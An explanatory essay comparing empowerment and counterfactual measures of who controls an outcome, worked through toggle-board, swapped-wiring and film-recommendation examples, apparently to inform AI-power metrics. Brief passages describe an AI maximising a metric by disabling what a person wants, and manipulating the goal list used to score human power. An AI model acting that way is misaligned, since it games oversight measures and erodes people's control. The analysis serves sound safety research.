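# When empowerment and counterfactual measures disagree about who holds control

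## What do the two kinds of measure count?

Measures of control quantify how far an agent, human or artificial, determines what happens. They matter most where several agents act on the same thing. When an AI assistant drafts an email and a person approves it, or a car steers itself while a driver watches, it is not obvious which of the two controls the result. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two reasons for measuring control: to recognise an AI system that is gathering power, and to track the power that people retain as such systems spread.

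Most of the proposed measures are of two kinds. Empowerment and related measures describe the range of results an agent could bring about, while counterfactual measures describe how the result would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise. All of them can be defined using the example of a lamp with a single switch.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure while looking for a quantity that any animal or robot could usefully increase, whatever its current task. Money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium all seemed to them special cases of having more options. A later survey, also titled *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

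Klyubin and colleagues used communication theory to measure an agent's influence. They treated its action as the signal sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. The more an observer could work out about the action from the later state, the more influence the agent had. Counting the agent's possible actions would measure influence poorly, because different actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions.

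The mathematics needs two quantities. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The unit is the bit. A lamp that is on half the time, at random, has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that never goes off has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once the action A is known:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

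Suppose a person puts the switch up with probability *p* and down otherwise, and the lamp follows the switch without fail. Knowledge of the switch then removes all doubt about the lamp, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the lamp's entropy. For someone who puts the switch up nine times in ten, that comes to about 0.47 bits. For someone who tosses a fair coin it is 1 bit, and no other value of *p* gives more. Empowerment is this maximum, taken over every possible distribution of actions:

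Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

In communication theory, the same quantity is the capacity of a channel. Because empowerment is a maximum over all distributions of actions, the lamp owner's is 1 bit whether or not she ever touches the switch. Her effective empowerment is the 0.47 bits that her actual habit carries. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on agency in AI systems, calls the freedom to range over all distributions the "free choice assumption", and borrows an example from Polani to show what the assumption leaves out. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option, so the actual empowerment is smaller.

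Where every action has exactly one result, empowerment has a simple form. The conditional entropy H(S | A) is zero, as with the lamp, so the task is to make H(S) as large as possible. Entropy is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by choosing its actions accordingly. The maximum is then

Empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable results)

A switch that turns a lamp on or off gives 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, and a slider with eight brightness levels gives 3. Adding a second switch wired to nothing to the on/off lamp raises the number of possible actions from two to four but leaves empowerment over the lamp at 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent on an infinite grid that can move up, down, left or right. Its four moves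 lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. Over two moves the agent has sixteen possible sequences, but they lead to only nine different squares, which gives about 3.2 bits rather than 4. Some researchers therefore count reachable states as a stand-in for empowerment that takes less computation. This shortcut fails when actions have uncertain results, and one then has to compute the channel capacity numerically.

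### Counterfactual dependence, responsibility and average effect

The other family starts from a philosophical idea about causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis held in 1973 that one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred had the second not occurred. For example, a person puts a switch up and a lamp comes on. If she had left the switch down, the lamp would be off, so the lamp's being on depends on her act.

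In Lewis's account, the imagined case keeps the past as it was until just before the act. Suppose she reached for the switch because dusk had fallen, and a street light came on outside for the same reason. If she had not touched the switch, dusk would still have fallen and the street light would still have come on, so the street light does not depend on her switch. Lewis's rule excludes backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if she had not touched the switch, it would still have been daylight and the street light would be off.

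Computer scientists express the same idea with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of the others. The lamp needs only one equation, lamp = switch. An intervention replaces whatever normally sets the switch with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Solving the equations again then shows what would have happened.

The plain dependence test gives an odd answer when there are more causes than the result requires. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an election with eleven voters and two candidates. If the vote is 6–5, the victory depends on each of the six winning votes, because changing any one of them would reverse the result. If the vote is 11–0, changing one vote makes it 10–1 and the same candidate still wins. By the plain dependence test, no single vote made a difference, even though nothing but the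 votes explains the victory.

Their remedy is to count how far the situation is from one in which the vote would matter. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0 and each winning voter has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election five other people must change their votes to bring the count to 6–5, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0 it would be 1/501. An act that is not a cause of the outcome at all, such as a vote for the loser, scores 0.

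The full definition also limits which changes one may imagine. Chockler and Halpern explain this condition with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, so the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw. It would depend on her throw after one change, removing Billy's, so her responsibility is 1/2. The extra condition prevents the same reasoning from making Billy responsible. If the fact that his rock missed is held fixed, his throw is not enough to break the bottle, so his responsibility is 0. This result requires a model that includes which rock hit. In a simpler model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both children count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it moves the argument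 to which model describes the world better.

Average effect is the measure most familiar from medical trials. It drops the question of what happened on one occasion and compares two interventions by their usual results. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the standard formula for a cause X and an effect Y that each take the values 0 and 1:

Average effect = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

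The notation "do" means that somebody sets X rather than just observes it. The lamp is certainly on with the switch up and certainly off with the switch down, so the average effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If the outcome is a quantity such as brightness, the average effect is the difference between the two expected values. Single-case dependence concerns whether this particular lamp would have been off on this particular evening if the switch had been down, and the answer can differ from the average when chance affects the outcome.

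### Both families are causal

Empowerment is an information measure, but it deals with causes, as counterfactual measures do. Ordinary mutual information measures only correlation. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) models an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the temperature and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts also depends on the temperature. In this model, the mutual information with sales is about 0.56 bits for shorts and only about 0.41 for advertising, so an owner who relied on it would try to get more people to wear shorts, which would not increase sales.

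Empowerment avoids the mistake because its inputs are interventions. Salge and colleagues state in their 2013 survey that the capacity must be computed from how the later state responds when somebody sets the action. Suppose a light sensor turns a lamp on at dusk, and a person always flips a disconnected switch at the same moment. The switch and the lamp would be perfectly correlated, but her empowerment over the lamp would be zero, because flipping the switch at other times has no effect on the lamp.

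Both kinds of measure use the same facts about what would happen under each action, but summarise them differently. Empowerment scores the most informative possible use of all the actions. Counterfactual dependence and degree of responsibility concern the action the agent performed. Average effect concerns the change from one named action to another.

With one switch, one lamp and no randomness, only four wirings are possible, and the measures agree on all of them, except that their signs may differ.

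| Wiring | Empowerment | Lamp depends on the switch | Degree of responsibility | Average effect of moving the switch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 bit | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Switch fitted upside down | 1 bit | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Lamp always on | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Bulb dead | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove a result for any system with a two-valued outcome and no randomness. If a fair coin decides whether to flip one input, the coin and the outcome share exactly 1 bit of information when flipping the input changes the outcome, and 0 bits when it does not. A fair coin maximizes the shared information here, so that amount is the empowerment, and whether flipping the input changes the outcome is the test for counterfactual dependence. The proof depends on the absence of noise,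 and LuValle and colleagues warn against applying the result to random systems.

### The choices behind every number

Computing any number in the table requires five choices: the outcome variable, the horizon, the distribution over actions, the default for comparison, and what to hold fixed about the other agent. The measures agree for the bare lamp because the obvious choices all lead to the same result. Every disagreement described in the later sections comes from one of these choices or from the scale of the scores.

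The outcome variable is the feature of the world whose control is in question. Klyubin and colleagues show why the choice of this variable matters with the example of turning a page of a book. Using the left hand or the right gives the same result if the outcome is only which page is open, but different results if it also includes what the reader feels. Similarly, if the outcome includes which hand works the lamp switch as well as whether the lamp is on, there are four distinguishable results, or 2 bits, but the person has no more control over the lamp than before. Klyubin and colleagues also chose to count only what the agent itself can perceive. A person who works the switch from another room and never sees the lamp then has no empowerment over it, although the lamp still depends on her act as much as ever. Other researchers count the state of the world whether or not the agent sees it.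 Goal-attainment power, a score built from the chances that a person would reach each of a set of possible goals, makes the choice of what to count explicit by listing the goals.

The horizon is how far ahead one looks. A stairwell lamp on a timer goes out five minutes after anyone presses the button. A minute after someone decides whether to press it, the lamp's state shows which they chose, so empowerment is 1 bit and the average effect is 1. An hour later the lamp is dark either way, and both scores are zero. One can also measure either the state at the end of the period or the whole course of it. Someone who can set an ordinary switch each minute for three minutes has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp's final state, but 3 bits over its three-minute history, which has eight possibilities. Klyubin and colleagues used the final reading in their basic definition, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues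 use the whole history.

Any measure based on information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If a knob has eight equally likely positions and only one lights the lamp, knob and lamp share about 0.54 bits. They share the most, 1 bit, when the knob is used so that the lamp is lit half the time. If the owner always leaves the knob in the one position that works, they share 0 bits, even though the lamp is on only because of where she left it. Researchers disagree about which distribution to prefer. Janzing and colleagues call the information under observed behaviour "factual" influence and the capacity "potential" influence. They favour the factual kind, partly because capacity can depend on actions so rare that there is little data about them. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) argues for potential influence because it is sometimes what one wants to know. A comparison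 of two named actions needs no distribution over actions.

A counterfactual comparison needs a default action to compare with the one in question. If a person moves an eight-step slider to the top, the effect on brightness is large compared with leaving the room dark and small compared with stopping one step lower. For AI systems, a common default is inaction. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes earlier work that defines harm by comparing how well off a person is when an AI system acts and when it does not, and models its own measure of disempowerment on that work. But inaction can be ambiguous. For a controller that dims the lamps in a house, it could mean that the controller leaves them as they are tonight, or that nobody ever installed it. Empowerment has no default, because the maximisation treats all the available actions equally.

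The last choice is whether to hold other people's actions fixed or let them vary. In the 11–0 election, if the other ten votes are held as cast, a single voter has zero empowerment over the result and an average effect of zero. Her degree of responsibility is 1/6 because its definition allows the other votes to change. If the other ten voters toss fair coins, they have a 252 in 1,024 chance of splitting 5–5, and her average effect rises to about 0.25.

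When the other agent can respond, a person's empowerment depends on what is held fixed. Suppose the lamp is on a staircase circuit, where flipping either of two switches changes its state, and an AI controller works the second switch with the policy of keeping the lamp on. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. If the controller's switch is held in place, the person can turn the lamp off, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the controller's policy is held fixed instead, the controller flips the lamp back on, and she has none. One could also let the controller choose a new policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) and *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguish post-policy interventions, which come after the agents have settled on their policies, from pre-policy interventions, which the agents know about in time to adapt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold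 the robot's policy fixed when they compute a person's empowerment, so their measure covers a robot that reacts by a fixed rule but not one that changes its rule.

Even with all five choices settled, the scores are on different scales. Empowerment is a logarithm with no fixed ceiling, and each doubling of the number of distinguishable results adds one bit. Degree of responsibility is either 0 or one of the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Average effect can be positive or negative and is measured in the units of the outcome, such as probability or brightness. If the eight-step slider is connected to a bulb ten times as bright, the average effect of moving the slider from dark to full is ten times as large, while empowerment stays at 3 bits.

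## Can a human have many options but no say over what matters?

A person can have great influence over details she does not care about but none over the one thing that matters to her. Whether a measure shows this depends mainly on the outcome variable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed an example, small enough to work out by hand, in which empowerment and the counterfactual measures disagree for this reason alone.

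### The toggle board

A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to get into one of them. Next to her is a board with seven on/off toggles that have no connection with the rooms. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a toggle or wait. An AI that does not know which room she wants chooses one of two settings for all three steps. The door setting lets her open the doors but disables the toggles, and the board setting does the reverse. Nothing happens by chance, and once she enters a room, she stays there.

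In the board setting she has eight distinguishable moves at each step, because she can flip any of the seven toggles or leave the board as it is. Trying a door adds nothing, since the door stays shut and the result looks the same as waiting. Each sequence of three moves produces a different history, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories:

Empowerment in the board setting = log₂ 512 = 9 bits

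In the door setting she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, which makes twelve histories. She can also stay in the hub throughout, which makes thirteen:

Empowerment in the door setting = log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits

An AI that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore choose the board setting, in which she cannot reach any room.

The toggle setting still has higher empowerment if we count only final states instead of whole histories. After three steps she can have changed up to three toggles, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 final patterns, or 6 bits. In the door setting she ends in one of five places, which gives about 2.32 bits. If we count whole histories, even two toggles would give 27, more than the door setting's thirteen, and 63 toggles would give 18 bits. With *m* toggles, *N* rooms and *T* steps, the two empowerments are T log₂(m + 1) and log₂(NT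 + 1), so the gap grows without limit as *m* increases.

The counterfactual measures give a different result. Suppose she wants room 3 and tries its door at every step in the board setting. She ends in the hub, as she would have if she had tried another door, flipped toggles or waited. Her location does not depend on her acts. Their average effect on it is zero, and so is her degree of responsibility for staying in the hub. The only other imaginable change is for the AI to switch settings, and then trying the door would take her out of the hub.

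Her location depends on what the AI did. If it had chosen the door setting, she would be in room 3, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1. Its choice changes her chance of reaching that room from 0 to 1. The AI has only two settings, so it has 1 bit of empowerment over where she ends up. She has 9 bits of empowerment, but none over which room she is in.

The two families of measures agree again when both use the same outcome variable. If the outcome is her location, her empowerment in the board setting is 0 bits. If the outcome is the position of the fifth toggle, it depends on whether she flips that toggle, and flipping it once has an average effect of 1. The 9 bits come from using the complete state of the world as the outcome.

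The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that in the real world too, people's goals are few and coarse compared with everything that can vary. Someone who wants a clean room does not care where each particle of dust lies. They therefore apply their result to earlier proposals that an AI assistant should maximise its user's empowerment without reference to goals.

The choice between early and late outcomes can have a similar effect. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people landed a simulated spacecraft with the arrow keys while an AI copilot tried to prevent crashes by ignoring many of their commands. When they used the craft's next position as the outcome, commands that carried more information were correlated with worse scores. When they used its final position, the correlation was positive, because a player whose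 craft has not crashed can still affect where it lands.

Economists have met the same difficulty in ranking sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options is the only method that satisfies three plausible axioms, though they call this method naive. Anyone who wants to give a door more weight than a toggle has to reject at least one of those axioms and needs some account of what a person might want.

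### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, supply such an account in the form of a list of possible goals. A goal is a condition of the world, such as the person being in room 3, and the AI need not know which goal she has. For each state *s* and goal *g* they define a capability C(s, g). It is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise,

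C(s, g) = γ × expected value of C(next state, g)

The next state depends on how the person would act if she were pursuing *g*, and on the AI's policy. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that takes something off for each step of delay. Capability is thus the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, reduced for delay. Goal-attainment power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

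Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1. Without discounting, someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If the list contains the four rooms, the door setting gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the board setting every capability is 0, so power is log₂ 0, or minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring that every state fulfils at least one listed goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement and allow γ and ζ to equal 1. The examples below also leave out the discount.

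Power is also counterfactual, but it compares possible goals, whereas the measures in the previous section compare possible acts. To calculate it, we hold the AI's policy fixed and imagine the person pursuing different goals. This requires a model of how she would behave under each goal, including her mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. Power should not depend on what the goals are called, it should rise with each capability, and adding an unreachable goal should not change it. A goal that is equally attainable in two states should not affect which state ranks higher. These four axioms lead to a sum that applies the same function to each capability. The fifth favours reliability by requiring power to rise when some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the function must curve upwards. Under the sixth, delaying all goals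 equally should never change a ranking, which means the function must raise capability to a fixed exponent above 1. The seventh requires power over two independent matters to add up, which is why the formula takes the logarithm of the sum. The formula for capability has a weaker basis, because their axioms allow several forms and they chose the simplest.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain the exponent by comparing two people. One can choose between two certain outcomes, while the other can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. With an exponent of 1, the first person's sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the second person's is 4 × ½ = 2, so both have 1 bit of power. With an exponent of 2, the second person's sum falls to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because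 it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose freely among *k* goals has log₂ k bits, and someone who gets one of them at random whatever she does has −log₂ k.

### When power exceeds empowerment

Heitzig and Potham also prove that power is at least as large as empowerment, which may be surprising given the toggle board. Their proof covers a single choice in which every final outcome is a goal, the exponent is 1, and the person always picks the best action for her goal. For each outcome, take its probability under the action most likely to produce it, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities. Power is then log₂ Z. No action makes an outcome more likely than its term in the sum, so no mixture of actions can carry more than log₂ Z bits into the outcome. For example, a switch that gives the intended one of two results nine times in ten, and the other result the rest of the time,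 provides log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits of power and about 0.53 bits of empowerment.

This is consistent with the toggle result, where the list of goals contained only the rooms. If each of the 64 final patterns were a goal, the board would give 6 bits of power, the same as its empowerment over the final pattern. Power falls below empowerment when a person can influence things that are not on the list of goals.

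The other two conditions also matter. With an exponent above 1, the proof covers only a version of empowerment that penalizes noise. For example, a switch that works six times in ten gives 0.03 bits of empowerment but −0.47 bits of power at an exponent of 2.

The third condition, that the person never chooses badly, matters most when she has many options. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and she is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With *k* options, she picks the right one with probability 9/(k + 8). At an exponent of 2, her power is greatest with eight options, at about 1.34 bits. With 64 options, her empowerment is 6 bits, but she picks the one she wants only one time in eight, and her power is 0 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore keep adding options beyond the eight at which an AI that maximised her power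 would stop.

### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect power and empowerment through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. It is the amount that an observer who watches what happens learns about which goal the person was pursuing. If G is the goal, with every goal on the list equally likely beforehand, and ξ is the history of states, then

Goal revelation = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

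They prove a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ Empowerment

I(A → ξ) is effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual actions carry into later states. The arrow denotes directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states, which makes it suitable for people who react to what they see as they act. Effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, including hers. Goal revelation cannot exceed effective empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

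B is a minimum that follows from power. An observer can guess the goal by looking at which goal came true. If the person usually attains what she pursues, the guess is usually right, and a theorem known as Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain. For *N* goals,

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where e = 1 − 2^Power/N is the most often that the guess can be wrong, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. If *e* is no better than blind guessing, B is 0. The proof requires goals that cannot come true together, and for this purpose Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first goal a person reaches.

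On the toggle board, the four quantities have these values in bits:

| Setting | B | Goal revelation | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Board works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the door setting, the surplus of 1.70 bits comes from being able to choose when to enter a room. In the board setting, she could use the toggles to signal which room she wants. That would raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits, but the doors would stay shut.

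Because B is smaller than power, the chain does not contradict the proof that power can exceed empowerment. For the switch that works nine times in ten, all four quantities in the chain are about 0.53 bits, while power is 0.85.

High power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, which in turn guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. On the toggle board, for example, empowerment can be 9 bits while goal revelation is zero. In random environments without such irrelevant controls, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the quantities were correlated but far from interchangeable.

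### The swapped interface

Goal revelation can also be high when a person attains none of her goals. Suppose she has two buttons, A and B, that open doors A and B. She presses the button for the door she wants, and nine times in ten that door opens. Otherwise neither door opens. Then somebody crosses the wires, so that each button opens the other door, and she keeps pressing as before.

An observer who knows the wiring learns the same amount about her goal in both cases. Nine times in ten a door opens and identifies her goal, which gives 1 bit, and one time in ten the observer learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. When the wires are crossed, the observer infers from an open door B that she wanted A.

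| | Normal wiring | Crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Which door opens depends on her button | yes | yes |
| Average effect of pressing A, not B, on door A opening | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Chance of getting the door she wants | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.53 bits | 0 |

Whenever a door opens, the other would have opened if she had pressed the other button, so her degree of responsibility is 1 under either wiring. By both empowerment and the counterfactual measures, she determines which door opens, yet with crossed wires she never gets the one she wants. Agreement between the measures is therefore not enough to establish control, if control includes being able to get what one is aiming for. Only the average effect changes when the wires are crossed. It becomes negative, and we can't tell whether that is good or bad for her without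 knowing which door she wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version for any number of goals. They assume that, under the normal wiring, someone who pursues one goal never attains a different one. Reassigning the results so that no goal keeps its own then leaves goal revelation unchanged and reduces every capability to zero. So no statistic that stays the same under such a reassignment can guarantee that people attain any of their goals. Records of use can reveal the swap if they include each person's goal. People would get the door they want 90% of the time under the normal wiring and 0% of the time under the crossed wiring, compared with 45% if their goals had no connection with the results.

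The result assumes that she keeps the same policy. She might instead notice the swap and start pressing the other button, and her chance of success would then return to 0.9. Heitzig and Potham's model allows for such learning because human behaviour can depend on the AI's past actions, so her power would rise once she had adapted.

There is good evidence that people can adapt to a fixed reversal. In *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* (Gastrock, ’t Hart and Henriques, 2024), 32 people moved a cursor whose direction was the mirror image of their hand's. They learned to compensate within 90 trials, though some did much better than others, and those who had received an explanation compensated almost at once. In a second, online study, the skill lasted at least three days.

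Reddy and colleagues had considered a similar swap on a keyboard, where scrambling the letters leaves the information from keys to characters unchanged. They tried to exclude confusing layouts by also measuring how closely people's commands follow the situation in front of them, assuming that a confused user gives more random commands. They tested this with twelve people and a mouse that moved the cursor at an unknown angle. Their program adjusted the angle to maximise the combined information, and it usually settled on either normal control or a complete reversal. Participants could handle the reversal, and one wrote, "I imagined just doing the opposite of what I normally did."

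But adaptation takes repeated attempts and visible results, so a person who makes a decision only once cannot learn. If the AI crossed and uncrossed the wires at random before each press, she could not learn either, but then her button would carry no information about which door opens, and her empowerment would be zero. The measures therefore miss the problem only when the wiring is stable and she does not yet understand it. A defender of empowerment could reply that she has the power to open either door and lacks only the knowledge. That is reasonable for the crossed wires but not for the toggle board, where she could not get into a room even with full knowledge.

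### Who chooses the list of goals?

Goal-attainment power gives sensible answers in both examples because the list contains the goals that matter. Suppose we add seven more goals, one for turning on each toggle. The board setting now allows seven goals and gives log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of power, while the door setting still allows four and gives 2 bits. This reverses the ranking, although the person still wants only to get into a room. The formula counts turning on a toggle and entering a room equally because one of the axioms requires that power not depend on the goals' names.

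Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, for instance when some goals come in many more variations than others, and that somebody could manipulate the list. The AI itself could do so. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot whose task is to maximise power can manipulate the choice of goals.

As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. This would bring back the original problem on the toggle board, where the board setting would give 6 bits of power and the door setting about 2.32. They also suggest drawing the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, or giving more weight to the goals that a particular person seems to have. Either approach could give the rooms more weight than the toggles. But weighting goals by person requires the AI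 to form beliefs about what that person wants, which Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to avoid.

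## Can a human be free to choose while an AI settles the outcome?

At the toggle board, the person could not get into a room no matter what she did. In many real arrangements, nothing blocks the person. An AI makes a proposal, and she is free to refuse it but nearly always agrees. Her options concern exactly the thing she cares about, but she leaves most of them unused.

### Eight films and a recommendation

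Suppose a person picks one of eight films and watches whichever she picks. Before she picks, an AI recommends one. She takes the recommendation 95% of the time and otherwise picks the film she wants. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the film she wants is never the recommended one and is equally likely to be any of the other seven.

Her empowerment over the film is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however often she agrees.

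The AI can only recommend, so its empowerment depends on how she responds. If her habit stays fixed, the AI's most informative strategy is to recommend all eight films equally often, which makes the film uncertain by 3 bits. Someone who knows the recommendation is still unsure whether she followed it and, if not, which of the other seven she took:

H(film | recommendation) = h(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.43 bits

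AI's empowerment = 3 − 0.43 = 2.57 bits

Here h(0.05) is the entropy of an event with a 5% chance. The AI therefore has almost as much empowerment over the film as she does, although it cannot select anything itself.

The counterfactual measures give different answers depending on which variable one imagines changing:

| What changes | Chance that a different film results | Most information it could carry into the film |
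|---|---|---|
| Her act | 100% | 3 bits |
| The AI's recommendation | 95% | 2.57 bits |
| Her wish | 5% | 0.14 bits |

The average effects equal the percentages. For example, if she wants neither film 3 nor film 4, switching the recommendation from 3 to 4 raises the chance of film 4 from 0 to 0.95.

The film depends on her act every evening, so her act always has a degree of responsibility of 1. On the evenings when she follows the AI, her wish has a degree of responsibility of 0. Her wish would matter only if she ignored the advice, but ignoring it would already change the film, and the definition excludes imagined changes that alter the result by themselves. By the same test, a clerk who stamps every form unread would also have a degree of responsibility of 1. We can detect the AI's part only with a counterfactual that changes the recommendation or the wish.

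### Why the two capacities are not shares

The 3 bits and 2.57 bits add up to 5.57 bits, but a choice among eight films contains only 3 bits, so the two figures can't be read as a division of control in which the human holds slightly more than half.

The two calculations assume different behaviour from the same person. To use all 3 of her bits, she would have to pick every film equally often whatever the AI recommended, and its recommendations would then carry no information about her choice. The AI has its 2.57 bits only while she keeps to her habit, so she and the AI cannot both use all their bits at the same time.

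The information carried by actual behaviour can be divided among its sources. If the AI recommends all eight films equally often, the recommendation accounts for 2.57 of the 3 bits, her wish for another 0.14, and chance, which decides whether she follows the advice that evening, for the remaining 0.29. These shares depend on which source is counted first. Counting the wish first gives it only 0.05 bits and leaves 2.67 for the recommendation, because the two can never coincide and so are not independent.

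### Actual and potential difference-makers

Philosophers of biology have faced the same problem with genes. Changes to many things in a cell would alter a protein, and biologists want to know which of those things deserve to be singled out. C. Kenneth Waters proposed in 2007 that biologists often look for actual difference-makers. Weber explains in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these are causes that actually vary within a population and whose variation explains the variation in the effect. A potential difference-maker would change the effect if it varied, whether or not it ever does.

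Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantify the distinction between actual and potential difference-making. They measure the information between a cause that somebody sets and its effect, and they vary the probability distribution over the cause. They use the frequencies found in a real population to measure actual difference-making, and spread the probability over all possible states, usually equally, to measure potential difference-making. Janzing and colleagues separate factual from potential influence in much the same way.

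One example is a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells can splice (cut and rejoin) the gene's transcript in different ways to make 38,016 different proteins. Within one fly's brain, the neurons all have the same DNA but splice the transcript differently. The actual variation in splicing carries log₂ 38,016 ≈ 15.2 bits, while the DNA carries 0, even though changing the DNA would change the protein.

The film chooser resembles the DNA. Her act is a potential difference-maker worth 3 bits, but her acts hardly vary once the AI has made its recommendation. Empowerment measures potential difference-making, though it uses the most informative distribution over her acts, which need not be an equal distribution. In the film example, the two distributions are the same.

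Weber objects to both ways of measuring. Actual variation depends so heavily on how common each state is in a particular population that comparing populations means little. The figure of 15.2 bits is correct only if all the splice variants are equally common, which is unlikely in any real brain. Potential variation includes absurd possibilities, such as a genetic code that changes after every step of building a protein. Weber prefers to count only relevant possibilities, those that natural processes could produce with reasonable probability and that would leave the rest of the organism working normally.

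A comparable measure for people would count an unused option only if the person might realistically take it. A film she would choose in a different mood would count, but one in a language she does not understand might not. The difficulty is then deciding which options are realistic. After years of accepting recommendations, she may have become unlikely to refuse one, and it is not obvious whether an option she has stopped considering should still count.

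### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment applies the idea of actual difference-making to an agent's own habits. For the film chooser it is 0.43 bits, the uncertainty about what she will pick once the recommendation is known. If she follows the AI more or less often, the measures change as follows:

| How often she follows the AI | Her empowerment | Her effective empowerment | AI's empowerment | Chance that a changed wish changes the film |
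|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 bits | 2.40 bits | 0.60 bits | 50% |
| 80% | 3 bits | 1.28 bits | 1.72 bits | 20% |
| 95% | 3 bits | 0.43 bits | 2.57 bits | 5% |
| 100% | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits | 0% |

These figures treat the recommendation as part of the situation in which she acts. If one leaves it out and pools the records of many evenings, her acts and the films share the full 3 bits even when she always follows the AI. Her acts vary in these records only because the recommendations do. The directed information that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use avoids this error if the recorded state of the world includes the recommendation.

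Effective empowerment depends on how much a person's actions vary, so it is zero for someone who pursues one goal without error or hesitation. Suppose another person loves film 5, ignores the AI and picks film 5 every evening. She always gets what she wants by her own act. But her act is certain in advance, like that of Polani's footballer in front of an open goal, so her effective empowerment is zero, the same as for someone who obeys the AI every time.

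Varying the goal separates the two people. Suppose the independent chooser is equally likely to want any of the eight films and always picks the one she wants. Across all eight goals, her choices carry 3 bits of information, while the obedient person's choices still carry none beyond the recommendation. A zero for a single known goal is therefore no evidence that a person lacks control, and an observer who has seen a person pursue only one goal cannot tell the two cases apart.

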